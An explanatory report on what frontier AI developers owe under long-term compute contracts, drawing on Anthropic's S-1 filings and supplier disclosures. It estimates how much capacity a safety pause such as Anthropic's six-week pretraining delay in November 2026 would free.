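# What an AI developer can do with contracted computing capacity during a safety pause

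## Compute contracts and what a training pause leaves idle

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains models at or near the limit of what AI can do, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. This takes computing capacity, or compute, which comes from data centers full of accelerators. Accelerators are chips built for AI work, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Developers use part of their compute for training, which produces a model. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, runs the model through a very large body of data. Developers use the rest of their compute for inference, which means running a trained model to produce output for customers or for themselves.

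A safety pause is a developer's decision to delay or stop some or all of its capability work (the training runs and experiments that make models more capable) out of concern about what those models might do. A developer can make that decision in a day, but its compute contracts run for years, and many require the same payment whether the machines are in use or switched off. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's obligations fall in the 12 months after September 2026.

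### Why developers rent, and why suppliers want long terms

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a set of estimates from a research group that tracks the AI industry, lists Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave among the companies that rent it to them. But Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab belong to parent companies that own enormous numbers of chips. If either lab paused training, its parent company would mainly have to decide which division gets the machines.

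Most of the world's AI chips belong to hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025. Neoclouds are smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, and the largest is CoreWeave.

Developers rent because chips and buildings have to be paid for before they earn anything, and a young company rarely has the cash. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025, its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how one large order of Google TPUs was financed. Anthropic agreed to lease the machines for five years. A new company with no other business then borrowed from investors against that promise to buy the racks and lease them to Anthropic. Anthropic's lease payments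 cover the interest and repay the debt, and the racks serve as collateral if the payments stop. Broadcom, a supplier that profits from the order, promised to absorb part of the investors' losses if Anthropic defaults.

The interest rates on this debt reflect the risk that a developer stops paying. Investors accepted 5.75% on the largest portion, which Broadcom has promised to back, but wanted 8.5% on a smaller portion without that promise. Epoch AI treats the difference as an upper limit on the promise's value, because holders of the backed debt are also repaid first.

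According to the *2025 Annual Report* of CoreWeave, a compute supplier, its customers generally buy a set amount of capacity for several years, about five on average, and must pay whether they use it or not. CoreWeave borrows against those contracts to build capacity. Such a supplier can't easily excuse a customer from paying during a pause, because it needs the customer's payments to service its own debt.

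Developers, for their part, sign early because compute is scarce. Anthropic procures compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, and admits that it has underestimated its needs in the past (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). So a developer that pauses this month is paying for capacity it ordered a year or more ago, and has more on order.

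### The main forms of contract

In a cloud service, the supplier owns and runs everything and the customer pays for use. Large customers usually also accept a minimum commitment, which is the least they must spend over the contract's life. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's share prospectus on its agreements with Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which require minimum spending "regardless of actual usage". Suppliers may deliver the capacity in tranches, which are blocks with their own delivery dates and, often, their own cancellation terms. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic can cancel any Microsoft tranche that Microsoft has not delivered.

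Under a hosting contract, the developer gets particular chips for its own use, while another company houses, powers and maintains them. These contracts can also include minimum commitments. Anthropic's 2026 agreement with Google, which Sean describes as a hosting deal, has one. Anthropic is also moving toward an approach it calls Anthropic Direct. According to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, partners secure the land, power and buildings and manage the data centers, and Anthropic leases the compute inside. Anthropic is doing this partly to depend less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell it compute and also compete with it.

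A chip lease, like the TPU order above, covers only the machines. The developer pays rent to the owner of the racks and has to arrange a building and electricity separately.

A data-center lease, by contrast, provides a building with power and cooling, and the tenant installs the chips. There may be several companies between the AI developer and the landlord. At Lake Mariner, a site Epoch AI examines, TeraWulf puts up the buildings with borrowed money. Fluidstack, a data-center operator, rents them for an initial ten years, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack. Google has agreed to step in if Fluidstack stops paying. Anthropic could pause training without disturbing these arrangements as long as it kept paying Fluidstack.

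Contracts for buildings and power also run longer than those for chips. Global Data Center Hub contrasts Anthropic's five-year equipment leases with power and data-center arrangements that have initial terms of 20 years. Anthropic says its strategy is to secure the buildings early and defer the larger spending on accelerators. This gives a developer some flexibility in a pause, because it can hold off on chip orders it has not yet placed, though it must still pay rent on the building.

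Joint projects combine these forms. In Stargate, which OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced in January 2025, several companies are building data centers for OpenAI's use. Epoch AI counts Stargate as compute that Oracle provides to OpenAI, so from OpenAI's side it looks much like a cloud contract. In other projects, a joint venture with outside investors may own the data center. If a developer owns a share of the venture and also rents from it, any rent the developer manages to avoid during a pause is income the venture loses, and the developer bears part of that loss as an owner.

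### How take-or-pay and a true-up work

A take-or-pay term requires the buyer to pay for an agreed minimum quantity, even if the buyer doesn't use it. Such terms are common in energy projects. *Key Considerations in Energy Take-or-Pay Contracts* (Energy Law Exchange, 2013), from the law firm King & Spalding, explains that the buyer can fulfill the contract either by taking the minimum quantity and paying for it or by paying without taking it.

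The article contrasts take-or-pay contracts with take-and-pay contracts, under which the buyer must accept the goods. A take-and-pay buyer that refuses them is in breach and owes damages, but the seller often has to try to resell them and subtract the proceeds from its claim. A take-or-pay seller has no such duty, and it can keep all the proceeds if it resells what the buyer left. If compute contracts follow the energy pattern, a pausing developer does not breach its contract by switching its machines off, but it gets no credit when the supplier rents them to someone else, unless the contract provides for one.

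Definitions of take-or-pay differ on whether the buyer still owes the full amount when the supplier fails to deliver. Monash University's dictionary entry *Take or Pay Contract* describes a duty to pay whether or not the supplier delivers. Energy Law Exchange says that contracts typically subtract from the buyer's obligation whatever the seller failed to make available. Sean notes that Anthropic pays its cloud suppliers only as they hand over capacity, so its contracts look closer to the second definition.

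A true-up is the payment that makes up the difference when spending falls short of the minimum commitment. Suppose a small AI lab signs a 12-month cloud contract with a minimum commitment of $24 million and plans to use $2.5 million of compute a month. After six months it pauses, and its use drops to $0.5 million a month. The table compares this lab with a more cautious one that signed the same contract but planned to use only $2 million a month.

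| $ million | Plans 2.5 a month, no pause | Plans 2.5 a month, pauses | Plans 2 a month, no pause | Plans 2 a month, pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use, first six months | 15 | 15 | 12 | 12 |
| Use, last six months | 15 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| True-up | 0 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Total paid | 30 | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Each lab pays the larger of its minimum commitment and the price of the compute it uses. Pausing saves the first lab $6 million, the amount by which it had planned to exceed its minimum. The cautious lab saves nothing and pays $24 million for $15 million worth of compute, or 1.6 times the normal rate.

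The timing of the true-up can hide this. If it is due at the end of the year, the first lab's monthly invoices drop from $2.5 million to $0.5 million as soon as it pauses, and an outsider who saw only those invoices would think the pause had cut its costs by 80%, because the $6 million is not billed until later. Suppliers can charge for a shortfall sooner by setting milestones, which are spending targets with their own due dates. Microsoft includes milestones in some of the commitment contracts it offers ordinary cloud customers, and a customer that misses one gets a shortfall charge at that point.

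Microsoft issues that charge as prepaid credit, so the customer still gets some compute for its money, but compute bought with the credit does not count toward the commitment. Many gas contracts include a similar make-up right, which lets the buyer wait until a later year to collect gas it has already paid for, usually after taking that year's minimum. Such a right would be worth a good deal to a developer that expected to resume training, but very little to one that never returned to full use.

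A chip lease, or a contract for a fixed block of capacity like CoreWeave's, needs no true-up because the customer owes the price of the whole block from the start.

### Three kinds of pause

How much capacity falls idle depends on what the developer stops. The mildest pause delays one pretraining run while experiments and the training of other models continue. The machines reserved for that run are free during the delay, but researchers at the company will probably want them, so the pause may leave nothing idle.

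A developer can go further and stop all large training runs. It then has to define "large", and experiments below that threshold continue.

The most complete pause stops all capability work, including experiments, and leaves only inference for customers, safety research and routine operations. The developer would also have to stop using its own models to speed up capability research, because that use counts as inference but serves the same purpose as an experiment.

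How much compute a pause frees depends on whether it stops all capability work or only final training runs, which take up a modest share of a developer's compute. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference and half to research and development, which includes training. In 2024, most of the research and development share went to experiments and other research, and Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other labs. If both findings held today, stopping all capability work would free at most about half of a developer's compute, and stopping only the final training runs would free less than a quarter. These figures are rough because they combine data from two different years, some experiments are themselves large training runs, and research and development includes safety work that would continue during a pause.

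### The developer's choices

The example developer, an invented company, owes $70 billion for compute over the next 12 months. A training pause leaves some of its machines unused. It can use them to serve customers or do safety research, sublease them, or leave them idle, but it will still owe the full $70 billion. It can try to reduce that bill by assigning or cancelling its contracts, invoking a legal excuse, or negotiating an exit.

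1. Move the capacity to serving customers. The developer still owes $70 billion but may earn more to pay it with. CoreWeave advertises that its customers can shift machines "seamlessly" between training and inference, which is a sales description. Demand is the less certain part. Anthropic's customers can often cut their use or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out.
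2. Move it to safety research. This brings in no revenue, and outsiders need some way to check that the research is not capability work under another name.
3. Resell it. In a sublease the developer rents the capacity on to someone else and still owes its supplier in full, with the new tenant's rent to set against the cost. In an assignment it transfers the contract itself, which takes the debt off its hands only if the supplier agrees to release it. The new user may well be another AI developer. Displacement is the share of the released capacity that other developers then use for capability work.
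4. End or shrink contracts under their own terms. What is possible varies a great deal from one contract to the next. Zinner reports that Anthropic can leave its agreements with SpaceXAI on 90 days' notice once an initial period ends, but can end the Amazon agreement only if Amazon seriously breaches it and fails to put things right.
5. Claim a legal excuse. Force majeure clauses excuse a party from performing after listed events outside its control, and a government order to stop might count as one. A developer that chose to pause has a harder case to make.
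6. Negotiate a way out. The supplier accepts less than the contract entitles it to, normally in return for a payment or some other concession.
7. Pay for idle machines. The developer saves little beyond running costs, such as fuel under those power contracts that pass the cost through to it.

The developer can also ask for future contracts to include a right to pause. This wouldn't change the $70 billion already due, but it could make a later pause cheaper.

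## Listing what is owed, to whom and when

To judge what a pause would cost, an outsider needs a schedule of the developer's obligations. This table lists each contract's supplier, the minimum the developer must pay, the dates, and anything that could reduce the payment. Anthropic published most of the material for one in late 2026 in its Form S-1, the registration statement that a company must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public in the United States. OpenAI has no such filing, so its schedule has to rely on suppliers' filings and company announcements, and it has large gaps.

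### Start with the latest version

Companies usually amend an S-1 several times before the shares go on sale, and the figures can change each time. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated October 26, described the largest contracts but left the total of the company's commitments blank. Anthropic filled in that total on November 2 and raised it on November 10. The table combines figures from Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) and EconoTimes. The second and third rows were calculated by subtraction.

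| $ billion | November 2 amendment | November 10 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026 | 69.8 | 70.7 |
| Due after that, up to the end of 2030 | 377.7 | 380.9 |
| Due later, nearly all of it from 2031 to 2045 | 447.9 | 449.3 |
| Total | 895.4 | 900.9 |

EconoTimes gives no reason for the $5.5 billion increase, but new contracts are the most likely one. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the total covers contracts that Anthropic signed after September 30 as well as those already in force on that date, so it can grow whenever the company signs a contract between two filings. Individual commitments also change between filings. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the original filing and the first amendment.

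Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on November 17. Anyone relying on the November 10 figures should first compare them with that version.

A reader also has to gather the total from several places. Anthropic's table of contractual commitments leaves out leases signed but not yet begun by September 30. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) reports an estimated $451.2 billion in future payments on those leases, about half of the $900.9 billion total.

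The full total leaves out some expected payments. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements with no fixed value. The company excludes these payments because the amounts depend on how much capacity the suppliers provide, when they provide it and on what terms.

### Anthropic's main suppliers

The table below lists the largest lines for which Anthropic has disclosed an amount. SpaceXAI is the AI subsidiary of the rocket company SpaceX.

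| Supplier | Amount | Period | If Anthropic uses less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, hosting | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | True-up |
| Amazon, cloud | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | True-up |
| Microsoft, cloud | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Minimum still due, except on undelivered tranches that Anthropic cancels |
| SpaceXAI, cloud | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Monthly fees continue until one side ends the contract |
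| Broadcom, chip lease | Quarterly rent, of which Anthropic can postpone up to $42.0 billion | Financing agreement dated March 31, 2026 | Rent still due |
| Google and others, further TPU capacity | Estimated $125 billion to $150 billion, outside the total | 2028 to 2031 | Depends on delivery, deployment and price |

The wording before each amount matters because "at least" means the amount is a minimum. The three amounts given as minimums, for Google, Amazon and Microsoft, total $276.2 billion, or 31% of everything Anthropic has committed to.

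The "up to" figure is a ceiling, and the amount Anthropic must pay may be far smaller. Zinner reports that Anthropic's spending with SpaceXAI will reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, which Anthropic expected to happen in December 2026. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic would be out of both its SpaceXAI agreements by the end of May 2027 if it gave notice at the earliest date in each. Even at the full rate from the start, the eight months from October 2026 to May 2027 would cost $24.8 billion, about a fifth of the ceiling.

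What Anthropic owes Broadcom is easy to count twice. An Anthropic subsidiary leases chips from Broadcom and owes rent every quarter. Under a separate agreement, Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes (promises to pay later) in place of that rent. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, points out that Anthropic can never draw the money as cash, so a schedule should list the notes and the rent they replace as one bill. Paying with notes makes that bill larger because they carry 9% annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the principal each quarter. After a year, $1 billion of rent grows to about $1.09 billion. Notes issued while Anthropic is in what the agreement calls a Breach Period carry 13%.

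This kind of financing could help a pausing developer keep cash during the months when the machines earn least, but the developer would still owe the rent afterward, with interest.

### Checking against the suppliers' own filings

A developer's filing may leave out the names of some suppliers, so the next step is to read what the suppliers have filed. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, did this for Anthropic and found 18 relationships with suppliers, investors and hosts. The two sides named each other in only four, those with Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX.

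Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion over seven years to Akamai, a cloud and content-delivery company. As with some other suppliers, the prospectus does not mention Akamai, and the commitment appears only in Akamai's own filings. The $900.9 billion may already include this amount, so a careful schedule would give Akamai its own line without adding the $11.6 billion to the total.

Small suppliers' disclosures are a better place to look for what a developer owes than large suppliers'. Anthropic's payments to Akamai average about $1.66 billion a year, equal to 39% of Akamai's revenue, and Akamai told its investors about the contract because of its size. Google's contract is ten times larger per year but equals only about 4% of the revenue of its parent company, Alphabet, which never names Anthropic in its 2026 filings. Amazon is an exception, because it names Anthropic even though the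 commitment equals only 1.5% of Amazon's revenue a year.

Comparing the amounts that companies report can sometimes suggest who an unnamed customer is. SpaceX reported that a "Customer B" brought in $5.03 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Anthropic reported spending $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the same quarter. Cape Fear Advisors treats the match as only suggestive because neither company's filing connects the two, but notes that Bloomberg has reported that Customer B is Anthropic.

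Even a published contract can hide some terms, because SEC rules let a company black out information that it treats as confidential and that is not material to investors. Rijo found that Anthropic had removed the price of each pod of chips and the amounts of capacity that unlock further financing from Amazon. Outsiders can therefore see much of what Anthropic owes in dollars, but they often have to estimate how many chips the money buys.

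### Three classes of obligation

Once the lines are in place, each needs a label that shows how firm it is. Anthropic's obligations fall into three classes.

**Owed regardless of use.** The clearest examples are the Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimums, which total $276.2 billion over the life of the contracts.

**Owed only once capacity is delivered.** This category includes most of the $451.2 billion in leases that had not begun by September 30, because the landlord or chip owner still has to deliver the space or chips. It also includes part of the three cloud minimums, since Anthropic pays only as capacity arrives. According to Sean, Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was running late. If that delay affects the capacity meant for Anthropic, some of Anthropic's payments will move to later years.

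**Conditional or terminable.** In the November 2 amendment, Anthropic reported about $213.8 billion in arrangements subject to "exercisable termination rights or contingent conditions prior to commencement". Cape Fear Advisors gives examples. Nscale, a neocloud, only has to make its best efforts to obtain financing for the capacity it has promised. Lambda, another neocloud, has to secure a lease on its facility, or $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment ends. The contract with the chipmaker AMD depends on agreement about prices, financing and other terms.

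Many of these conditions depend on the supplier or its lenders. Anthropic's commitment to Lambda, for example, is uncertain because Lambda could lose its building, but a pause at Anthropic would not cause that loss, and Anthropic cannot use the condition to end the commitment at will. How much of the $213.8 billion Anthropic could end by choice depends on the termination rights in each contract.

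The classes also overlap. The three sums above add up to $941.2 billion, more than the $900.9 billion total, even though they leave out SpaceXAI. Much of the overlap probably comes from leases that have not begun and also depend on financing or permits. An outsider therefore can't subtract the conditional class from the total and treat the rest as firm and already running.

It works better to classify each line as of the day the pause would begin. Capacity the supplier has delivered by then goes in the first class. Capacity still to come goes in the second, with its expected delivery date, unless a condition remains unmet. The classification changes from month to month. Microsoft's contract started only in November 2026, so a schedule drawn up that October would have shown nothing delivered under it. A schedule drawn up in 2028 may show most of that capacity running.

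### What falls due during a pause

The conditional class makes up 24% of the $895.4 billion total in the November 2 amendment, but only $4.3 billion, or 6%, of the $69.8 billion due in the first 12 months. Almost all of these payments come after September 2027, when suppliers expect to have their financing and buildings in place.

Cape Fear Advisors' breakdown gives a rough idea of the rest of that year's bill. About $45.8 billion goes to longer-term contracts such as those with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom. Subtracting this and the conditional $4.3 billion leaves $19.7 billion, which is presumably for SpaceXAI because it is close to six months of payments at the full rate.

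If the example developer's $70 billion had the same make-up as Anthropic's commitments, about $4.3 billion of it would be conditional. A developer that pauses for a year would therefore gain very little by waiting for a supplier to fail to meet its conditions.

A pause of more than 12 months would extend into a period of much larger payments. Anthropic's payments total $70.7 billion in the first 12 months, then average about $117 billion a year over the next 39 months, to the end of 2030. From 2031 to 2045 they average about $30 billion a year. The peak could be higher, because Anthropic's total excludes further TPU capacity that would arrive between 2028 and 2031.

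These are averages, and an outsider who knows only a contract's total and dates can easily get the yearly payments wrong. Sean spreads the cloud minimums evenly over each contract, which gives $16.5 billion a year for Google, $11.0 billion for Amazon and $6.7 billion for Microsoft, or about $34 billion in total. But Anthropic's table of commitments, as Cape Fear Advisors reports it, shows only $29.2 billion for 2027 and $44.4 billion for 2028 across these three and other suppliers. The minimums evidently start low and rise as the suppliers deliver more. Spreading them evenly therefore overstates the cost of an early pause and understates the cost of a later one.

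### Why press accounts disagree

In the last week of October, three writers covering Anthropic's S-1 gave very different totals for the company's commitments. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, gave $441 billion in the headline. Forlini gave "up to $567 billion", and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gave roughly $800 billion.

Anthropic left the total blank, so anyone who wanted one had to choose what to include. A narrow count might include only the fixed minimums. A broader one also includes SpaceXAI's ceiling, the leases that have not begun, or the further TPU capacity for which Anthropic gives only an estimate. The further TPU capacity alone can raise the total by up to $150 billion.

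Other counts include different sets of contracts. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* adds up deals from a single period. AIStockWire's ledger, which put Anthropic's total at $671.5 billion on November 14, includes ceilings at full value but keeps data-center leases in a separate table because tenants often resell leased capacity as cloud compute. If a neocloud rents a building and sells Anthropic the computing inside, the neocloud's rent comes out of what Anthropic pays, so an industry-wide list that included both contracts would count some money twice.

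These totals may all be correct, but an outsider who takes the Google figure from one account and the total from another will end up with a schedule whose items don't add up to the total.

### Why a deal's headline value is not a debt

Most of Anthropic's $900.9 billion is a promise to pay for computing that it has not yet received, in some cases from buildings that don't exist yet. That part is not debt in the ordinary sense, which is payment due for something the borrower has received. Radar Digital likewise describes the earlier total as neither debt that is fully due nor expenses already incurred. News reports usually give the largest figure attached to a deal, and readers often take it for money that the developer already owes.

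The SpaceX contract shows how far a contract's total price can differ from what the developer must pay. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (May 2026) reported a price of $1.25 billion a month for about three years, or nearly $45 billion in total. But the contract has a 90-day notice period, and three months at that price cost $3.75 billion. Once Anthropic is free to give notice, the smaller figure is closer to what it is bound to pay at any given time.

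For Google, Semafor's *Anthropic increases spending on computing, chips* (2026) gave a reported $200 billion over five years, or $40 billion a year. The filed minimum is $121.3 billion over a little more than seven years, which averages $16.5 billion a year. Zinner cautions that the two figures may not cover the same agreements. The reported $200 billion could, for instance, include some of the TPU capacity that Anthropic lists separately. Until someone establishes what the earlier figure covered, a schedule should use the filed minimum and should not record the difference as a cut.

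Semafor's figure for Amazon, $100 billion over a decade, was slightly below the filed minimum of $110 billion. No standard discount converts a headline value into an obligation, because nearly all of the Amazon headline value was firm, while most of the SpaceX value was not.

A headline may also describe another company's debt. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts the borrowing behind one TPU lease at roughly $36 billion. The company that buys the chips owes that money to its lenders, so only the rent belongs on Anthropic's schedule.

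A developer that pauses for a year has to pay whatever falls due in that year, including commitments that an accountant would not have counted as debts when the pause began. For Anthropic, that amount is $70.7 billion, about 8% of the total reported in headlines.

### OpenAI's contracts

AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion in compute contracts signed by OpenAI. The amounts come from suppliers' filings and company announcements. Like the figures for Anthropic, they are face values, and some are upper limits.

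| Supplier | Face value | Can OpenAI cancel? |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle (Stargate) | About $300 billion | The documents don't state |
| Microsoft (Azure) | $250 billion | The documents don't state |
| Amazon (AWS) | About $138 billion | The documents don't state |
| CoreWeave and Cerebras | $42.4 billion together | In part |

The Amazon figure is the $248 billion of Amazon's contracts that AIStockWire attributes to the two developers together, minus Anthropic's $110 billion minimum. OpenAI made the Azure commitment in October 2025 as part of its corporate restructuring. Cerebras is a chipmaker that also sells computing.

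The schedule needs only one line for Stargate, because listing a separate sum for it alongside Oracle's $300 billion would count the same computing twice.

OpenAI's contracts with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon add up to $688 billion, or 94% of the total. The available documents don't cover cancellation, and AIStockWire warns against taking that to mean OpenAI has a right to cancel. OpenAI might be as firmly bound to Microsoft as Anthropic is, or it might be able to leave on a few months' notice. Based on these documents, OpenAI could owe anywhere from nothing to the full $688 billion even if it used none of the capacity.

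The timing of payments matters as much as their total in judging whether OpenAI could afford to pause for a year. If OpenAI had to pay the $730.4 billion evenly over ten years, it would owe $73 billion a year, close to what Anthropic owes in its first 12 months. Over five years, it would owe $146 billion a year. If payments grew with delivery, as Anthropic's do, less would be due in the early years in either case.

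Suppliers' reports can supply some of the missing information. Cloud companies publish their backlog, the value of contracts for services they have yet to provide. Sean puts Amazon's at roughly $578 billion on September 30, 2026. If Amazon counted both developers' contracts in full, they would make up about 43% of that backlog. The total can help readers check whether a reported contract is plausible, but it combines many customers' contracts and doesn't show the exit terms for any of them.

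A supplier that goes public may disclose far more. In May 2026, SpaceX published the monthly price, end date and notice period of its Anthropic contract in the filing for its share sale, five months before Anthropic's S-1 became public. Outsiders could learn OpenAI's terms the same way if a supplier's contract with OpenAI is too large to leave out of its filing.

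## Estimating how much capacity a pause frees

A schedule of obligations shows how large a developer's compute bill is. A pause frees only the part of that bill that pays for the work the developer stops. An outsider can estimate that part by multiplying three numbers:

freed cost = annual bill × share of the stopped activity × fraction of the year

The developer still owes this amount. The payment schedule gives the bill, and the length of the pause gives the fraction of the year. The share is harder to find because developers rarely disclose how they divide their compute.

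### What developers use compute for

Large training runs produce the models that a developer releases. Each run begins with pretraining and continues with post-training, in which the developer teaches the model to follow instructions, solve problems and behave as intended. Post-training often includes reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it to make successful behavior more likely.

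Experiments make up most of the remaining research. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) includes in this category trial runs at various scales, synthetic data generation, and the training of models that a company never releases.

Inference mostly serves customers. Where the figures allow it, an outsider should count the researchers' own use of the models with experiments.

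Published estimates usually cover only the final training runs that produced released models. A developer that stopped every large run would also stop its biggest trial runs, so it would free somewhat more capacity than those estimates include.

### Evidence on the shares

The most recent evidence is Anthropic's S-1. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers.

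The older figures in the table come from Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's spending in 2024 and its later comparison of Anthropic with MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. The last column comes from Denain and Wu, who used slightly different periods for the Chinese companies.

| Developer and period | Research and training | Serving customers | Final runs as a share of research and training |
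|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion (74%) | $1.8 billion (26%) | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half | No estimate |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion (60%) | $2.7 billion (40%) | No estimate |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Most of $8.9 billion | Less than a third | No estimate |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million (79%) | $38 million (21%) | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million (95%) | $9 million (5%) | 12.3% |

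The OpenAI figures for 2024 are out of date. The company spent $6.8 billion on compute that year, and Epoch AI reports that it has committed to about $50 billion for 2026. The 2024 split is also approximate. It relies on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter are projections. OpenAI also spread its research compute costs over "multiple years", which Epoch AI guessed meant two. Assuming three years instead would raise the research and training share only from 74% to 77%.

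Anthropic's split for 2025 is also an indirect estimate. Press reports gave revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, which is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. Epoch AI treated the other 60%, or $2.7 billion, as inference spending. The S-1 suggests that serving customers took a smaller share in 2026. Research spending may have grown faster than serving costs, or the two sources may count costs differently. Where they conflict, the S-1's cost tables are the better source because the company prepared them and is answerable for errors under securities law.

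The two developers' splits aren't fully comparable either. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's model Claude through their cloud services. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that Anthropic pays for the compute used for those sales, which was roughly 10% of its total compute in 2025. OpenAI did not pay for the compute that Microsoft used to sell OpenAI's models. If Anthropic's figures also left out this compute, research and training would make up about 67% of its 2025 total instead of 60%.

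Final training runs are a small part of total compute spending at all three companies in the last column. Multiplying that column by the research and training share gives about 7% at OpenAI, 12% at Z.ai and 18% at MiniMax. The MiniMax figure is the least certain because one video model accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated training cost, and Denain and Wu estimate that model's cost at anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding MiniMax's video models lowers final runs from 22.6% of its research and training spending to about 12%.

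These are shares of spending, and a dollar does not always buy the same amount of computation. Denain and Wu note that chips used for experiments tend to sit idle between jobs or after failures, while developers keep the hardware busy during a final training run. A new user of machines that had run experiments might therefore get more computation out of them than the developer did.

### Why the timing of a pause matters

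An annual share can mislead, because a large training run uses many machines for only a few months. Epoch AI estimates that the run behind GPT-4.5, a model OpenAI released in early 2025, used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Using 60,000 chips for 120 days at $2 would cost about $346 million. That is 5% of OpenAI's compute spending for 2024, but about 15% of what it spent during those 120 days.

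If OpenAI had paused for six weeks in the middle of that run, it would have freed about three times as much capacity as the annual share implies. A six-week pause on large runs when none was planned would have freed nothing. The formula should therefore use the share of capacity that the activity would have taken during the pause.

Unlike a cancelled run, a delayed run still needs its machine time later, so the developer must find that capacity again. If it has promised the machines to customers in the meantime, it may have to extend the delay or rent more machines.

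### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He made the announcement in a follow-up to his September essay calling for slower AI development (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

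*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security" before training its next generation of models. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developer intends) and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

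In this pause, which was the mildest kind, Anthropic continued its other, smaller-scale research and moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work.

A month earlier, Anthropic had seemed unwilling to slow down by itself. Mowshowitz read its S-1 filing as saying that the company would unilaterally accept embedded evaluators (outside experts who work inside a developer and check its safety practices), but that its other proposals for pacing AI development would work only if the whole industry took part. He also read it as saying that using AI to build better AI is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

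The delay went further than that reading would suggest, since no rival had to match it, but it gives little reason to expect a long pause. In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. The company's legal form would allow this. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which, according to the cover of its S-1, has to balance its stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects.

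The passage announcing the delay gives dates and reasons, but not the size of the planned run, the number of chips set aside for it, or their use until January.

An outsider can still roughly estimate the capacity involved. The first difficulty is the size of the bill, because it is growing so fast. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that this expense was 3.8 times as high in the first half of 2026 as in the first half of 2025. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the third quarter at nearly $10 billion, or close to $40 billion a year. The contracts call for $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September. For a delay that began in November, the right figure is probably between $40 billion and $70.7 billion a year.

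If two-thirds of Anthropic's compute goes to research and training, and final runs take between 9.6% and 22.6% of that, as at OpenAI and MiniMax, then final runs would use about 6% to 15% of the total. Over six weeks, the freed capacity would be worth between $0.3 billion and $1.2 billion. The true amount could be higher if the run would have occupied an unusually large part of Anthropic's machines from the start. It could also be lower, because final runs include post-training and Anthropic delayed only pretraining.

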